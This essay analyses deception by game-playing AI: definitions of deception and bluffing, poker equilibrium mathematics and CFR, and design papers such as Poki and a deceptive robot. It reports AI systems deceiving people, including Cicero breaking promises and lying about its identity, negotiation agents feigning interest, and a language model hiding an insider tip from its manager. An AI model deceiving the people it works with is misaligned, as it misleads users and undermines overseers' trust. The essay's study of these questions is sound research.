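# Designed and Emergent Deception in Game-Playing AI

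## What deception means in a game and how it can originate

Game-playing AI systems deceive when they benefit from leading other players to believe something false. In 2019 Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook (now Meta) and Carnegie Mellon University, made a large bet without holding the best cards, and its professional opponents folded. In 2022 Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, promised to help England against any invasion of the North Sea after agreeing with Germany to invade it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) counts both as deception. Pluribus's developers wanted a program that could bluff, but Meta had tried to make Cicero "largely honest and helpful".

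It is natural to call the first kind of deception designed and the second emergent, and to worry more about the second. Whether that greater worry is justified depends on whether the origin of a deceptive behaviour changes how dangerous it is, how easily anyone can detect it, and who is accountable for it. These questions have no clear answers until the terms are clearly defined.

### Deception, lies, bluffs and feints

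The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definitions. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. To lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Unlike lying, deception doesn't require a statement. In an example from Kant, a man packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Deception also has to succeed, while a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it.

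A bluff is an action, such as a large bet, that represents a stronger position than the player holds. Bluffing works because a player who bets only on good hands reveals them by betting. Noam Brown, who helped build Pluribus, made this point in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, which also contrasts bluffing with lying. The contrast is correct in that a bet is not a statement, but it doesn't settle whether a bluff deceives.

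A feint is a visible move made to draw attention away from the real plan. In the video game StarCraft II, which hides much of the map from each player, DeepMind's program AlphaStar sent forces to places it was not going to attack. Bluffs and feints do not use words, but Cicero negotiated in English, so it could also do something that looks like lying.

The traditional definition of deception is hard to apply to machines because it requires an intention, and people disagree about whether programs have any. Park and colleagues drop that requirement. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, so a system can deceive without having beliefs or goals. They look for a regular pattern of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human, and that makes sense as a way of winning, pleasing a user or imitating text. They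 use this definition because they think a dispute about machine minds should not delay the response to a harm that anyone can observe.

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, also do not require intention, but they add that the false belief must prompt an action that benefits, or could benefit, the system that sent the signal. A successful poker bluff meets this condition because the bluffer wins the pot when the opponent folds.

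### A definition that requires intention

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in 2023, which requires some game theory to understand. Poker is an imperfect-information game, meaning that players cannot see everything relevant, such as the other players' cards. In chess, both players see the whole board. When Facebook AI announced Pluribus, it gave this difference as the reason poker calls for bluffing and chess does not. A strategy, or policy, is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that could come up. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In training, reward is the score a program is trained to increase, such as chips won, and self-play means that a program improves by playing against copies of itself.

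Ward's definition uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of a game's chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing which of these influence which. An analyst can use the arrows to ask what a player would have done if something had been different. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) works through a small war game of this type.

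A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows its type, but its opponent does not. The signaller either defends or retreats. The opponent sees this choice and then either attacks or holds back. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise.

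In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending, but would earn only 1 by retreating because the opponent would attack. When the opponent sees a defence, holding back is the right choice nine times in ten. Neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the weak signaller keeps defending as if it were strong, which is effectively a bluff.

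Under Ward's definition, one player deceives another about a proposition when three conditions hold:

1. The deceiver intentionally causes the other player's decision.
2. The other player believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The deceiver does not believe the proposition.

Each term can be tested by how a player behaves. A player believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false. In the war game, the opponent holds back but would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it believes that the signaller is strong. This belief is false when the signaller is weak.

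Under the test for intention, a player intends an outcome if it would be content to switch to some other policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway. If the opponent were certain never to attack, a weak signaller would retreat, because retreating would earn it 3 and defending only 2. It defends only to prevent the attack, so by this test it intends to prevent it. The third condition holds because the signaller observes its own type, and Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) note in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that Ward's framework does not allow an agent false beliefs about what it directly observes.

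Ward's "intention-based" definition does not require a mind and is nearly as behavioural as the one Park and colleagues give in *AI Deception*. The difference is that Ward requires the effect on the other player to be the reason for the behaviour, while Park and colleagues require only that the false beliefs arise systematically and serve some end other than truth.

The two definitions differ on whether imitation can count as deception. Language models often repeat common misconceptions from their training text, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because the model systematically spreads false beliefs in pursuit of something other than accuracy, namely predicting how a text continues. They anticipate the objection that imitating text is the only way to build an accurate model, and reply that imitation becomes a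 problem when it reliably leads a system away from the truth.

Under Ward's definition, the same behaviour fails the first condition. The model would produce the same sentence even if the reader's reaction were fixed in advance, so the reaction was not part of the reason for it. The behaviour may also fail the third condition if the model otherwise acts as though the claim were true.

A program can also meet the behavioural definition of deception in a game without meeting Ward's test for intention. In Werewolf, hidden killers sit among villagers who vote each round on whom to execute. A program might deny being a werewolf only because human werewolves in its training data did. If the villagers believe the denial and the program survives the vote, the behavioural definition is met. But if the program would have given exactly the same denial whatever the villagers were going to do, it did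 not intend to deceive them under Ward's test.

Observers need experiments to tell these cases apart. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a ranking from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through the shape of its body. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat, but by instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may simply have learned that whining opens doors. Its owner can test this by looking sceptical. If the dog carries on regardless, it is probably not tracking what its owner believes.

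Their example of the highest level, which they call tactical deception, is a human poker player whose bluff depends on how the opponent will read it. Pluribus fits that description less neatly because it does not adapt to its opponents' observed tendencies. Brown and Sandholm call this a fixed strategy in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*.

The behavioural definition is the more workable of the two for comparing many systems, because an observer can often apply it using only a game record. But it does not distinguish a copied phrase from a calculated trick.

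### How the behaviour arose, and whether anyone wanted it

Starace and colleagues distinguish systems explicitly designed to deceive from systems that came to deceive while pursuing something else, and they call the second a qualitatively different problem. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in the social deduction game Among Us, draws on a similar contrast between "engineered" and "emergent" deception. The contrast conflates how the behaviour got into the system with whether the developers wanted it there.

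Five origins cover the known cases reasonably well.

- **Programmed** deception is written in by hand, as a rule or as a term in the objective. In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) a simulated mobile robot chose among deceptive paths, and it fooled people over repeated encounters more effectively than a random choice of tricks did.
- **Computed** deception appears when an algorithm solves a game for its equilibrium, with no rule that mentions deceiving. Libratus, the two-player poker program that preceded Pluribus, bluffs for this reason.
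- **Learned** deception is behaviour that training reinforced because it earned reward. Negotiation agents that Meta researchers trained in 2017 feigned interest in items they did not need, so that they could later give them up as a concession.
- **Imitated** deception comes from human examples in the training data. One group trained a Werewolf program on the logs of human games.
- **Instructed** deception is what a language model does when someone tells it to deceive or gives it a role that requires deceiving. GPT-4 has played the secret killer in Hoodwinked, a text game in which the killer has to lie to win.

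The boundaries between these origins are not sharp. A poker solver and a reinforcement-learning agent may both improve through self-play, but the solver approaches an equilibrium that the rules of the game already determine, while the agent keeps whatever happened to score well. If developers reward deception directly, it counts as programmed, even though the agent must still learn how to deceive. A system's deception can also have more than one origin. Cicero combined a language model trained on human Diplomacy messages with a planning component, so its row in the table below is a simplification.

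Researchers also call deception spontaneous when a language model deceives without being told to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) finds good evidence that models deceive on instruction and some evidence that they do so spontaneously. In one example of spontaneous deception, a model playing a stock trader hid its use of an insider tip from its manager. "Spontaneous" refers only to the missing instruction, so it is not a sixth origin. The behaviour still came from training, through imitated text or reward, and it is often hard to say which.

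It is uncertain whether a model that is instructed to deceive is actually deceiving. Smith and colleagues doubt that playing a deceptive character means a model aims to mislead anyone, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists role play among the ways to say something false without lying.

Setting the origins against the developers' wishes gives this picture:

| Origin | Intended | Unintended |
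|---|---|---|
| Programmed | Deceptive mobile robot | – |
| Computed | Libratus | – |
| Learned | AlphaStar | Meta's negotiation agents |
| Imitated | Werewolf program | Cicero |
| Instructed | GPT-4 in Hoodwinked | – |

The empty cells are empty for different reasons. The first is almost empty by definition, because nobody writes a deceptive rule without wanting deception. The second could be filled if a company ran an equilibrium solver on price negotiations without considering that the solution might include bluffs. The last could be filled as soon as a user tells a model to deceive against its developer's wishes.

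Some of the placements are judgement calls. AlphaStar is listed as "intended" only on the inference that a team training a program to win StarCraft II would welcome a good feint. The "unintended" label covers both deception that developers failed to foresee and deception they failed to prevent. The negotiation team reported that its agents had learned to deceive "without any explicit human design", while Cicero deceived other players even though Meta had taken active steps to prevent it.

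The poker solver best shows why the two questions need separate answers. Its developers wanted it to bluff. "The computer can't win at poker if it can't bluff," said Frank Pfenning, then head of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, which built Libratus, in the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Yet no one programmed in when to bluff, or even the concept of bluffing. According to another Carnegie Mellon account, the techniques in Libratus use no expert knowledge of poker or human data and are not specific to poker. Facebook AI likewise described Pluribus as having taught itself with no examples or guidance on strategy.

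Pluribus's developers supplied the game and a procedure for finding strong play, and betting on some weak hands turned out to be part of strong play. The bluffing is designed if we are asking what the developers wanted, but emergent if we are asking where the behaviour came from. Classifying Pluribus as "designed" and Cicero as "emergent" therefore applies a different criterion to each.

### Consent

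A poker bluff troubles nobody partly because the players know that bluffing is part of the game and choose to play anyway. This reason has little to do with either question.

Some philosophers have built this into the definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugo Grotius held that one cannot lie to a person who has expressly consented to hear untruths, because that person has given up the right the lie would violate. Thomas Carson reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. On his account, two hardened negotiators who misstate their limits, each knowing that the other does the same, are not lying because neither is vouching for the truth of what they say. Critics find definitions like Grotius's too narrow and morally lax, since they excuse some untruths by not counting them as lies.

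It seems better to define deception without reference to consent. An opponent who folds the better hand because of a bluff may have a false belief, whether or not they agreed to the risk of being misled. Consent is relevant to whether the bluff wrongs them.

*The Moral Poker Face* examines László Mérő's argument, based on game theory and Kantian ethics, that bluffing is permissible in everyday life as well as in games. The paper argues against this that Mérő's case relies on everyone knowing that bluffing is part of the game, and that people in everyday life, such as car buyers and voters, lack that knowledge and have not agreed to play.

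Even players' agreement to be deceived has limits. Someone who joins a game of Diplomacy accepts that allies may break their promises about troop movements. It is much less clear that they accept being lied to about who or what their ally is, as when Cicero explained a ten-minute outage by telling a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Starace and colleagues raise a related worry that deceptive characters in video games could win a player's trust and draw out personal information that matters long after the game has ended.

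## Theory: why the best strategy in poker includes bluffing

Noam Brown points out that a player who bets only on good hands reveals them by betting. Simple algebra gives the exact rate at which a player should bluff, based on the sizes of the bet and the pot. The calculation doesn't involve psychology or a wish to mislead.

### The bluffing rate

Suppose two players have reached the last round of betting, with P chips in the pot. One of them, the bettor, holds a hand that is sure to win or sure to lose, and knows which, but the opponent doesn't. The bettor can bet b chips or check, which means betting nothing. If the bettor bets, the opponent can call, which means matching the bet and comparing hands, or fold, which means giving up the pot.

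Treat the chips already in the pot as belonging to nobody, so that folding earns the opponent nothing. Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins P + b chips against a bluff and loses b chips against a winning hand. Calling and folding are equally good when

q(P + b) − (1 − q)b = 0, which gives q = b/(P + 2b).

The opponent does best to fold every time if bluffs are rarer than this, and to call every time if they are more common.

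The bettor faces a similar calculation with a losing hand. Checking earns nothing. A bluff wins P chips if the opponent folds and loses b chips if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds with probability f, bluffing and checking are equally good when

fP − (1 − f)b = 0, which gives f = b/(P + b).

An equilibrium needs both conditions. If the bettor bluffs too rarely, the opponent will always fold, which gives the bettor a reason to bluff with every weak hand. But if the bettor bluffs too often, the opponent will always call, and the bettor will want to stop bluffing. The players reach equilibrium only when neither can gain by changing strategy. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, give the second formula from the opponent's side: a player must call at least P/(P + b) of the time, or the bettor can profit by bluffing with every weak hand.

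Under these formulas, when the bet is the size of the pot, one third of bets are bluffs and the opponent folds half the time. If winning and losing hands are equally likely, the bettor bets every winning hand and half of the losing ones. The 2022 paper *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* shows more generally that with a pot of 1 and a bet of n, the bettor bluffs with n/(1 + n) of the losing hands.

With a pot of 1 chip and a bet of 1 chip, the equilibrium strategy earns the bettor three quarters of a chip on average, whether the opponent calls or folds. A bettor who never bluffs earns only half a chip against an opponent who always folds, as does a bettor who bluffs with every losing hand against an opponent who always calls. At equilibrium the bluffs themselves break even, and the extra quarter of a chip comes from the winning hands, because the opponent now has to call half the time.

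Real poker hands vary in strength rather than being simply winners or losers, so the formulas need some adjustment. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, studied a model in which each player receives a random number between 0 and 1 and the higher number wins. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, solve it by the same indifference method. With a pot-sized bet, the first player bets the best 2/9 of hands and the worst 1/9, and checks everything in between. A third of the bets are still bluffs. But the opponent folds 5/9 of the time instead of half, because even a weak hand sometimes wins if the bettor checks, so a bluff has to work more often to be worth making. The bluffs come from the worst hands because middling hands win more often after a check.

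The opponent's folding rate also depends on who is likely to be ahead. When Ganzfried and Chiswick solved 100,000 small random games with pot-sized bets, the single calling rate that best fitted the solutions was 0.466, not 0.5, and opponents called less when the bettor's hands were stronger on average. Indifference conditions are still in use, however. *Limit Continuous Poker* (2026) applies them to a version of von Neumann's game in which the bettor chooses the size of the bet within limits.

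### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a poker game small enough to solve completely and presented it in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). The deck has three cards, here a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players antes 1 chip and takes one card. The first player can check or bet 1 chip. If the first player bets, the second player calls or folds. If the first player checks, the second player can also check or bet 1 chip. If both check, they compare cards. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds.

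Nobody should call with a Jack, which always loses, or fold a King, which always wins. Opening with a bet on the Queen is pointless because a Jack will fold and a King will call. Ruling out these choices leaves the equilibrium strategies below, where a is any number from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | First player opens | First player has checked and faces a bet | Second player faces a bet | Second player follows a check |
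|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability a | Folds | Folds | Bets with probability 1/3 |
| Queen | Checks | Calls with probability a + 1/3 | Calls with probability 1/3 | Checks |
| King | Bets with probability 3a | Calls | Calls | Bets |

The pot holds 2 chips when a player first bets, and the bet is 1, so the first formula gives a bluffing share of 1/(2 + 2), or a quarter of bets. When the second player has the Queen, the first player is equally likely to hold a Jack or a King, so betting the King three times as often as the Jack makes a quarter of the opening bets bluffs. The second player gets the same ratio after a check by always betting the King and betting the Jack a third of the time.

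How often the second player should call with a Queen follows from the first player's choice with a Jack. From here on, gains and losses include the antes. Checking a Jack always loses 1 chip. Betting it loses 2 chips against a King, which the opponent holds half the time, so the bluff must average 0 against a Queen to do as well as checking. If the second player calls with a Queen with probability c, the bluff earns −2c + (1 − c) against that card, which is 0 when c is 1/3. Averaged over Kings and Queens, the second player then folds to a bluff a third of the time, as the second formula requires.

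When both players follow these strategies, the first player loses 1 chip on average with a Jack, loses 1/3 with a Queen and wins 7/6 with a King. The average of the three is −1/18 for any allowed value of a, so going first is a slight disadvantage.

Because a can vary, the first player can play optimally without bluffing, which bears on the claim that good poker requires deception. At a = 1/3, the first player always bets the King and bluffs with a third of the Jacks. At a = 0, the first player never opens with a bet and still loses only 1/18 on average. The second player has only one optimal strategy, which includes bluffing with the Jack.

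Kuhn also found that bluffing disappears when the bet is at least twice the ante. With an ante of 1 chip, a second player who bluffs with a Jack after the first player checks gains 2 chips if the first player folds a Queen, but loses the bet if the first player has a King. The two cases are equally likely if the first player always checks the King, so bluffing isn't profitable when the bet is 2 chips or more.

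### How an algorithm finds the bluff

Full-scale poker has too many situations to solve by hand. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which approaches an equilibrium through many rounds of self-play. The designers of Libratus and Pluribus built on CFR.

CFR keeps a separate record for each information set, meaning each decision as it looks to the player who has to make it. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, each consisting of the player's own card and the betting so far. The algorithm starts by giving every available action the same probability, then repeats the following steps.

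1. **Counterfactual value.** For each action at an information set, the algorithm calculates the average payoff from taking that action, with all later choices following the current strategies. It weights the result by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to this point. The player's own probability of getting there is left at 1, as if the player had deliberately steered towards it, which explains the word "counterfactual".
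2. **Regret.** The algorithm subtracts the value of the current mixture of actions from the value of each action. A positive result means that always taking the action would have done better. The algorithm adds each result to a running total for that action.
3. **Regret matching.** In the next round, the algorithm chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. Actions with negative totals get probability 0. If no total is positive, all actions become equally likely again.
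4. **Average strategy.** After the last round, the algorithm outputs the average of all the strategies it has used, giving more weight at each information set to strategies that were more likely to reach it.

For example, suppose a player can raise, call or fold, and the running totals are 2 for raising, 2 for calling and 0 for folding. The player therefore raises half the time and calls half the time. In this round, raising is worth 3 chips, calling 1 and folding 0. The current mixture is worth 2, so the regrets are +1, −1 and −2 (taking the weight in step 1 to be 1), and the new totals are 3, 1 and −2. The positive totals sum to 4, so in the next round the player raises with probability 3/4, calls with probability 1/4 and never folds.

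The same arithmetic produces a bluff in Kuhn poker after one round. In the first round, both players choose at random. A first player who bets a Jack wins 1 chip half the time, because the opponent folds half of all hands, even Kings, and loses 2 chips the other half, for an average loss of 0.5 chips. Checking the Jack loses 1.25 chips on average, because the first player sometimes mistakenly calls a bet with it. The regret is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking, so the first player bets every Jack in the second round.

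By then, if CFR updates both players at the same time, the second player has stopped folding Queens and Kings. Every bluff with a Jack now loses 2 chips, while checking and then folding loses only 1. The totals become 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for checking, so in the third round the first player bluffs with a Jack 3/8 of the time. The bluffing rate keeps changing as each player reacts to the other, and its long-run average ends up between 0 and 1/3.

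These swings are the reason for the fourth step. Neller and Lanctot (2013) write in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that the most commonly misunderstood point about CFR is that the average strategy approaches an equilibrium but the final strategy does not necessarily do so.

The algorithm has no rule for bluffing. In the complete Kuhn poker program that Neller and Lanctot print, the only actions are "pass" and "bet", and the program uses the cards only to tell situations apart and to decide who wins. It has no separate category for weak hands to bluff with. It keeps a running total for betting a Jack, the lowest card, just as it does for every other action. If such a bet counts as deception, it is a clear case of computed deception.

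CFR gets close to an equilibrium because it shrinks both players' regret. If neither player could have done noticeably better with some fixed alternative, neither has much to gain by changing strategy. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, average regrets below some amount ε give strategies from which neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. The upper limit on average regret shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it. They ran CFR for 2 billion rounds on a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em. Within that simplified game, a perfect opponent could have won only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

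### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can do better than tie over time against an equilibrium strategy, as long as the players take each seat equally often. (In Kuhn poker, the loss of 1/18 in one seat cancels the gain of 1/18 in the other.) *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) explains this through exploitability, the average amount that a worst-case opponent could win, which is zero for an equilibrium strategy. If several equilibria exist, they all have the same value, and a player can use any of them without knowing which one the opponent has chosen.

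An equilibrium strategy for Kuhn poker is equally safe from exploitation whether it was found by a CFR program, a reinforcement-learning agent or a person working by hand. It had seemed that learning from reward alone would not reach an equilibrium, because the agent could keep changing its strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that learns to beat rock will switch to paper, then to scissors, and may keep cycling.

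Rudolph and colleagues tested this belief with more than 7,000 training runs on five games, including the bluffing game Liar's Dice. Deep-learning methods based on CFR and on two older game-solving techniques did not outperform generic methods that make well-rewarded actions more likely. The generic methods needed the right settings, including a stronger incentive to keep play random than is usual in single-player tasks. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) found bluffing in both a CFR program and an agent trained on reward.

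So for this class of games, the origin of a bluff does not affect how well the bluffer can play, but it could affect how often the player bluffs. A program playing first in Kuhn poker would be optimal with either a = 0 or a = 1/3, and the theory does not determine which of these values a given training method will produce.

An equilibrium strategy is "optimal" only in the sense that it protects against the strongest possible opponent. It doesn't try to exploit a weak opponent's mistakes. For example, never bluffing is the most profitable plan against an opponent who calls every bet, but an equilibrium player still bluffs.

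### Whether an equilibrium bluff deceives

A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game could publish it without giving the opponent an advantage. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker announces that a is 1/6. A second player who holds the Queen and faces a bet then knows that the chance of a Jack is a quarter. This knowledge doesn't help, because calling and folding are still equally good.

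On one view, bluffing in equilibrium is not deception because nobody has been misinformed. The economist Joel Sobel discusses this view in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), citing Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani. They define deception as inducing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them, and conclude that it cannot occur in a traditional equilibrium, where players' beliefs already take each other's strategies into account. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026), Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues reach a similar position by defining non-deceptive play as following a fixed mixture of actions that everyone knows. Equilibrium play in a zero-sum game fits this definition, so it is "not deceptive in our model". They treat the unpredictability that comes from randomising as distinct from deception.

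Sobel himself disagrees. He separates several ideas that ordinary speech runs together:

- A **lie** is a message whose accepted meaning is false.
- A message is **deceptive** if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have done.
- A message is **damaging** if another message would have led the receiver to a decision with a better result for the receiver.
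- A **bluff** is a deceptive action that the sender would not have chosen if the receiver had known the truth.

The Kuhn example passes the test for deception. When a is 1/6, the first player bets a Jack one time in six and a King half the time. Suppose the first player holds a Jack and the opponent holds the Queen. If the first player checks, the opponent estimates a 5/8 chance that the card is a Jack. If the first player bets, the estimate is 1/4. The bet makes the opponent's belief less accurate, even though the opponent has reasoned perfectly. It is also a bluff, since nobody would bet a Jack against an opponent who could see it, but it is not a lie.

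Checking with a King is deceptive by the same measure, since it lowers the opponent's estimate of the probability of a King from 3/4 to 3/8. Sobel also applies the definitions outside card games, to Hendricks and McAfee's model of feints, in which an attacker knows which of two fronts matters more and a defender gets only a rough signal of where the attacker's forces have gone. The equilibrium again involves randomising, and he counts the result as deception and bluffing without lies.

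The two sides are partly talking about different things, since the opponent can be right about how often the bettor bluffs and still be misled about the cards in this hand. Park and colleagues require a false belief, and an opponent who puts the chance of a Jack at a quarter does not hold one in any simple sense. But an opponent who folds a Queen to a bettor holding a Jack has made a losing choice that a more revealing action by the bettor would have prevented. Sobel's definition covers this case, but it also classifies a great deal of ordinary concealment as deception.

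Another problem with the view that nothing false is going on is that it assumes the opponent knows the bluffing rate. Anyone can learn this rate in Kuhn poker, but Ganzfried and Chiswick describe near-equilibrium strategies for full-scale poker as huge binary files that humans cannot make sense of. A professional playing such a program has to guess how often it bluffs in each situation, and may guess badly. The program's guarantee does not depend on those bad guesses, but the program can profit from them.

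### Luring an opponent who learns

Other forms of deception do depend on an opponent's mistakes. A pool shark plays badly until someone agrees to play for money, and then plays well. This works only because the victim expects the shark to keep playing badly. Ahmadi and colleagues study this kind of deception in repeated two-player games.

In their model, the opponent bases each choice on how often the deceiver has taken each action so far. They pay special attention to an opponent who picks whichever action would have scored best against all the deceiver's past actions. The "deception bonus" is how much more the deceiver can earn from the best planned sequence of actions than from announcing the best fixed mixture of actions and sticking to it.

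One example is a matching game. The deceiver chooses A or B. The opponent can either choose A or B, winning 1 from the deceiver if the choices match and losing 1 if they don't, or take a safe option worth almost nothing. If the deceiver announces its probabilities of choosing A and B, the best it can do is make them equal, which earns it 0.

Suppose the deceiver instead plays B, A, B, A and so on. Whenever the deceiver has played B more often than A, the opponent expects B and plays it, but the deceiver switches to A and wins 1 chip. When the counts are equal, the opponent takes the safe option and the deceiver wins nothing. After the opening rounds, the deceiver therefore wins 1 chip every second round. The opponent never detects the pattern because it counts actions without regard to their order.

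The bonus can be arbitrarily large in specially constructed games, but it is zero where the opponent has one action that is best whatever the deceiver does. Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the typical bonus by generating random games, with 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where the players' payoffs were unrelated, and in both it grew roughly in line with the number of rounds. They suggest that deception is useful in competition but adds little where players can find outcomes that suit them both. Even approximating the best sequence is computationally intractable in the worst case, including in zero-sum games.

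This kind of deception would fail if disclosed, because an opponent who knew the planned sequence could respond to it. Even undisclosed, it would earn no bonus against an opponent who played an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game. An equilibrium bluff loses nothing when the opponent knows the strategy behind it. Asking whether a player needs opponents with mistaken expectations therefore seems more useful than disputing the word "deception".

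Because its strategy is fixed, Pluribus does not lure opponents by losing one hand on purpose to set up a win in a later one. If a program were trained for reward against opponents who learn, luring could earn it more reward, and nothing in the mathematics of equilibrium would prevent it from learning to do so.

### More players, talk and shared interests

The guarantee behind equilibrium bluffing holds for two players with opposite interests. In other games, it can matter which equilibrium each player follows. Neller and Lanctot give the standard example of a couple choosing between a film and a football match. Each person earns 2 if they go together to the one that person prefers, 1 if they go together to the other, and 0 if they go separately. Going to the film together is an equilibrium, and so is going to the match together. In a third equilibrium, each randomises and earns only 2/3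 on average. If one person follows the film equilibrium and the other follows the football equilibrium, both get nothing.

Adding a third player to poker causes similar problems, even though the players' gains and losses still sum to zero. In some equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker, the second player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other without reducing their own. A player can therefore lose chips without making a mistake. John Nash and Lloyd Shapley found that their own three-person poker game has no well-defined value for some sizes of ante and bet. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) finds a range of possible bluffing rates at two particular pot sizes, but a fixed total rate at the others. Pluribus plays against several opponents at once, so the two-player theorem does not cover it.

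Talk also weakens the link between optimal play and deception. Sobel discusses a model by Vincent Crawford in which one player can announce a move before a two-player zero-sum game. If both players are fully rational, the listener ignores the announcement, so any lie deceives nobody. If some listeners believe announcements, a speaker who understands this can gain by lying to them. The rules of the game alone therefore don't determine whether lying helps the speaker.

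The case for deception is even weaker when players' interests overlap. Sobel proves that when sender and receiver want exactly the same outcomes, no message in equilibrium harms the receiver. He also considers a standard model in which their interests overlap only partly and sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. Deception can occur in equilibrium in this model, but every pattern of outcomes that an equilibrium can produce can also be reached without deception.

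The second player in Kuhn poker must sometimes bluff to play optimally. Diplomacy has seven players, constant negotiation and temporary alliances that benefit both sides, and no formula like b/(P + 2b) sets a correct rate of broken promises. A program that deceives its allies in Diplomacy therefore can't be defended on the grounds that the mathematics requires it, as a program that bluffs in poker can.

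## Design documents: what the builders of game-playing systems specified

The best evidence of what builders wrote into their systems, and what they hoped the systems would do, is the papers in which they describe them. The mathematics of poker explains only why a strong program bluffs. The systems range from a robot whose program searches for a useful false signal to a Stratego player whose training includes no reference to deception.

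### Poki: bluffing as a requirement

*The challenge of poker* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2002) describes Poki, a University of Alberta program that played Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards and shares up to five public ones. Poki's builders wanted it to bluff. *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* (Billings, 2006) lists bluffing as essential for a world-class poker program. A bluff can win the pot with a weak hand, and it creates doubt that leads opponents to pay more when the bluffer's hand is strong.

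Poki began by estimating two probabilities. Hand strength (HS) is the chance that its hand is currently the best, and positive potential (PPot) is the chance that a losing hand will improve enough to win. It combined them into an "effective hand strength":

EHS = HS + (1 − HS) × PPot.

A hand with a 30% chance of being ahead and a 40% chance of catching up if it is behind scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. Poki could therefore bet a hand that was probably losing. Poker players call this a semi-bluff, because the bet may make an opponent with a better hand fold, and the weak hand may still improve if the opponent stays in.

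A set of rules then turned this score, the state of the game and a statistical model of each opponent into probabilities of folding, calling and raising. Billings, who had played poker professionally, wrote the rules from his own rough estimates of what each bet would return. He leaves out the details, calling them "of limited scientific interest", although a reader would need them to see how far Poki's bluffs were programmed.

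Another version of Poki chose its bets by simulation. In each of many trials, it dealt the opponents cards that were plausible given their bets so far, then played the hand to the end twice, once after a call and once after a raise. It then took whichever action had earned more on average. If the simulated opponents folded often enough, raising with a poor hand would earn more than calling, so the program could bluff without a rule for bluffing.

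Billings reports that the simulations also produced check-raising, in which a player declines to bet, waits for an opponent to bet, and then raises. The betting rules used inside the simulation could not produce this play, and he calls it an "emergent property". A check-raise often makes a strong hand look weak, so the program deceived in a way that nobody had written into it, even though it contained a lot of hand-written poker knowledge.

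Billings acknowledges that the simulation's bets followed the strength of its hand too closely, because it nearly always took the action with the highest estimated value. An observant opponent could therefore judge the strength of the hand from the bets. Billings suggests that world-class play might require a randomised equilibrium strategy.

### A robot that leaves a false trail

Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, wrote deception into a robot much more directly. Their running example is a valuable robot hiding from enemy soldiers who are attacking a military base and may soon overrun it. The algorithm has four stages:

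1. **Decide whether to deceive.** The program checks whether the robot's payoff depends on what the other party does and whether their interests conflict. Both measures have to pass a numerical threshold.
2. **Choose the false picture.** In hide-and-seek, the seeker gains 10 for finding the robot and loses 10 for missing it. The program subtracts 20 from the seeker's payoff for searching the real hiding place and adds 20 for searching elsewhere. The altered payoffs are what the seeker should come to believe.
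3. **Choose the signal.** The program goes through the false signals available to it, uses a model of the seeker to predict the effect of each, and keeps the one that comes closest to the false picture.
4. **Act.** The robot gives the signal and then hides.

The program selects a signal because of its predicted effect on the seeker, so this robot comes closer than most game-playing programs to meeting Ward's test for intention.

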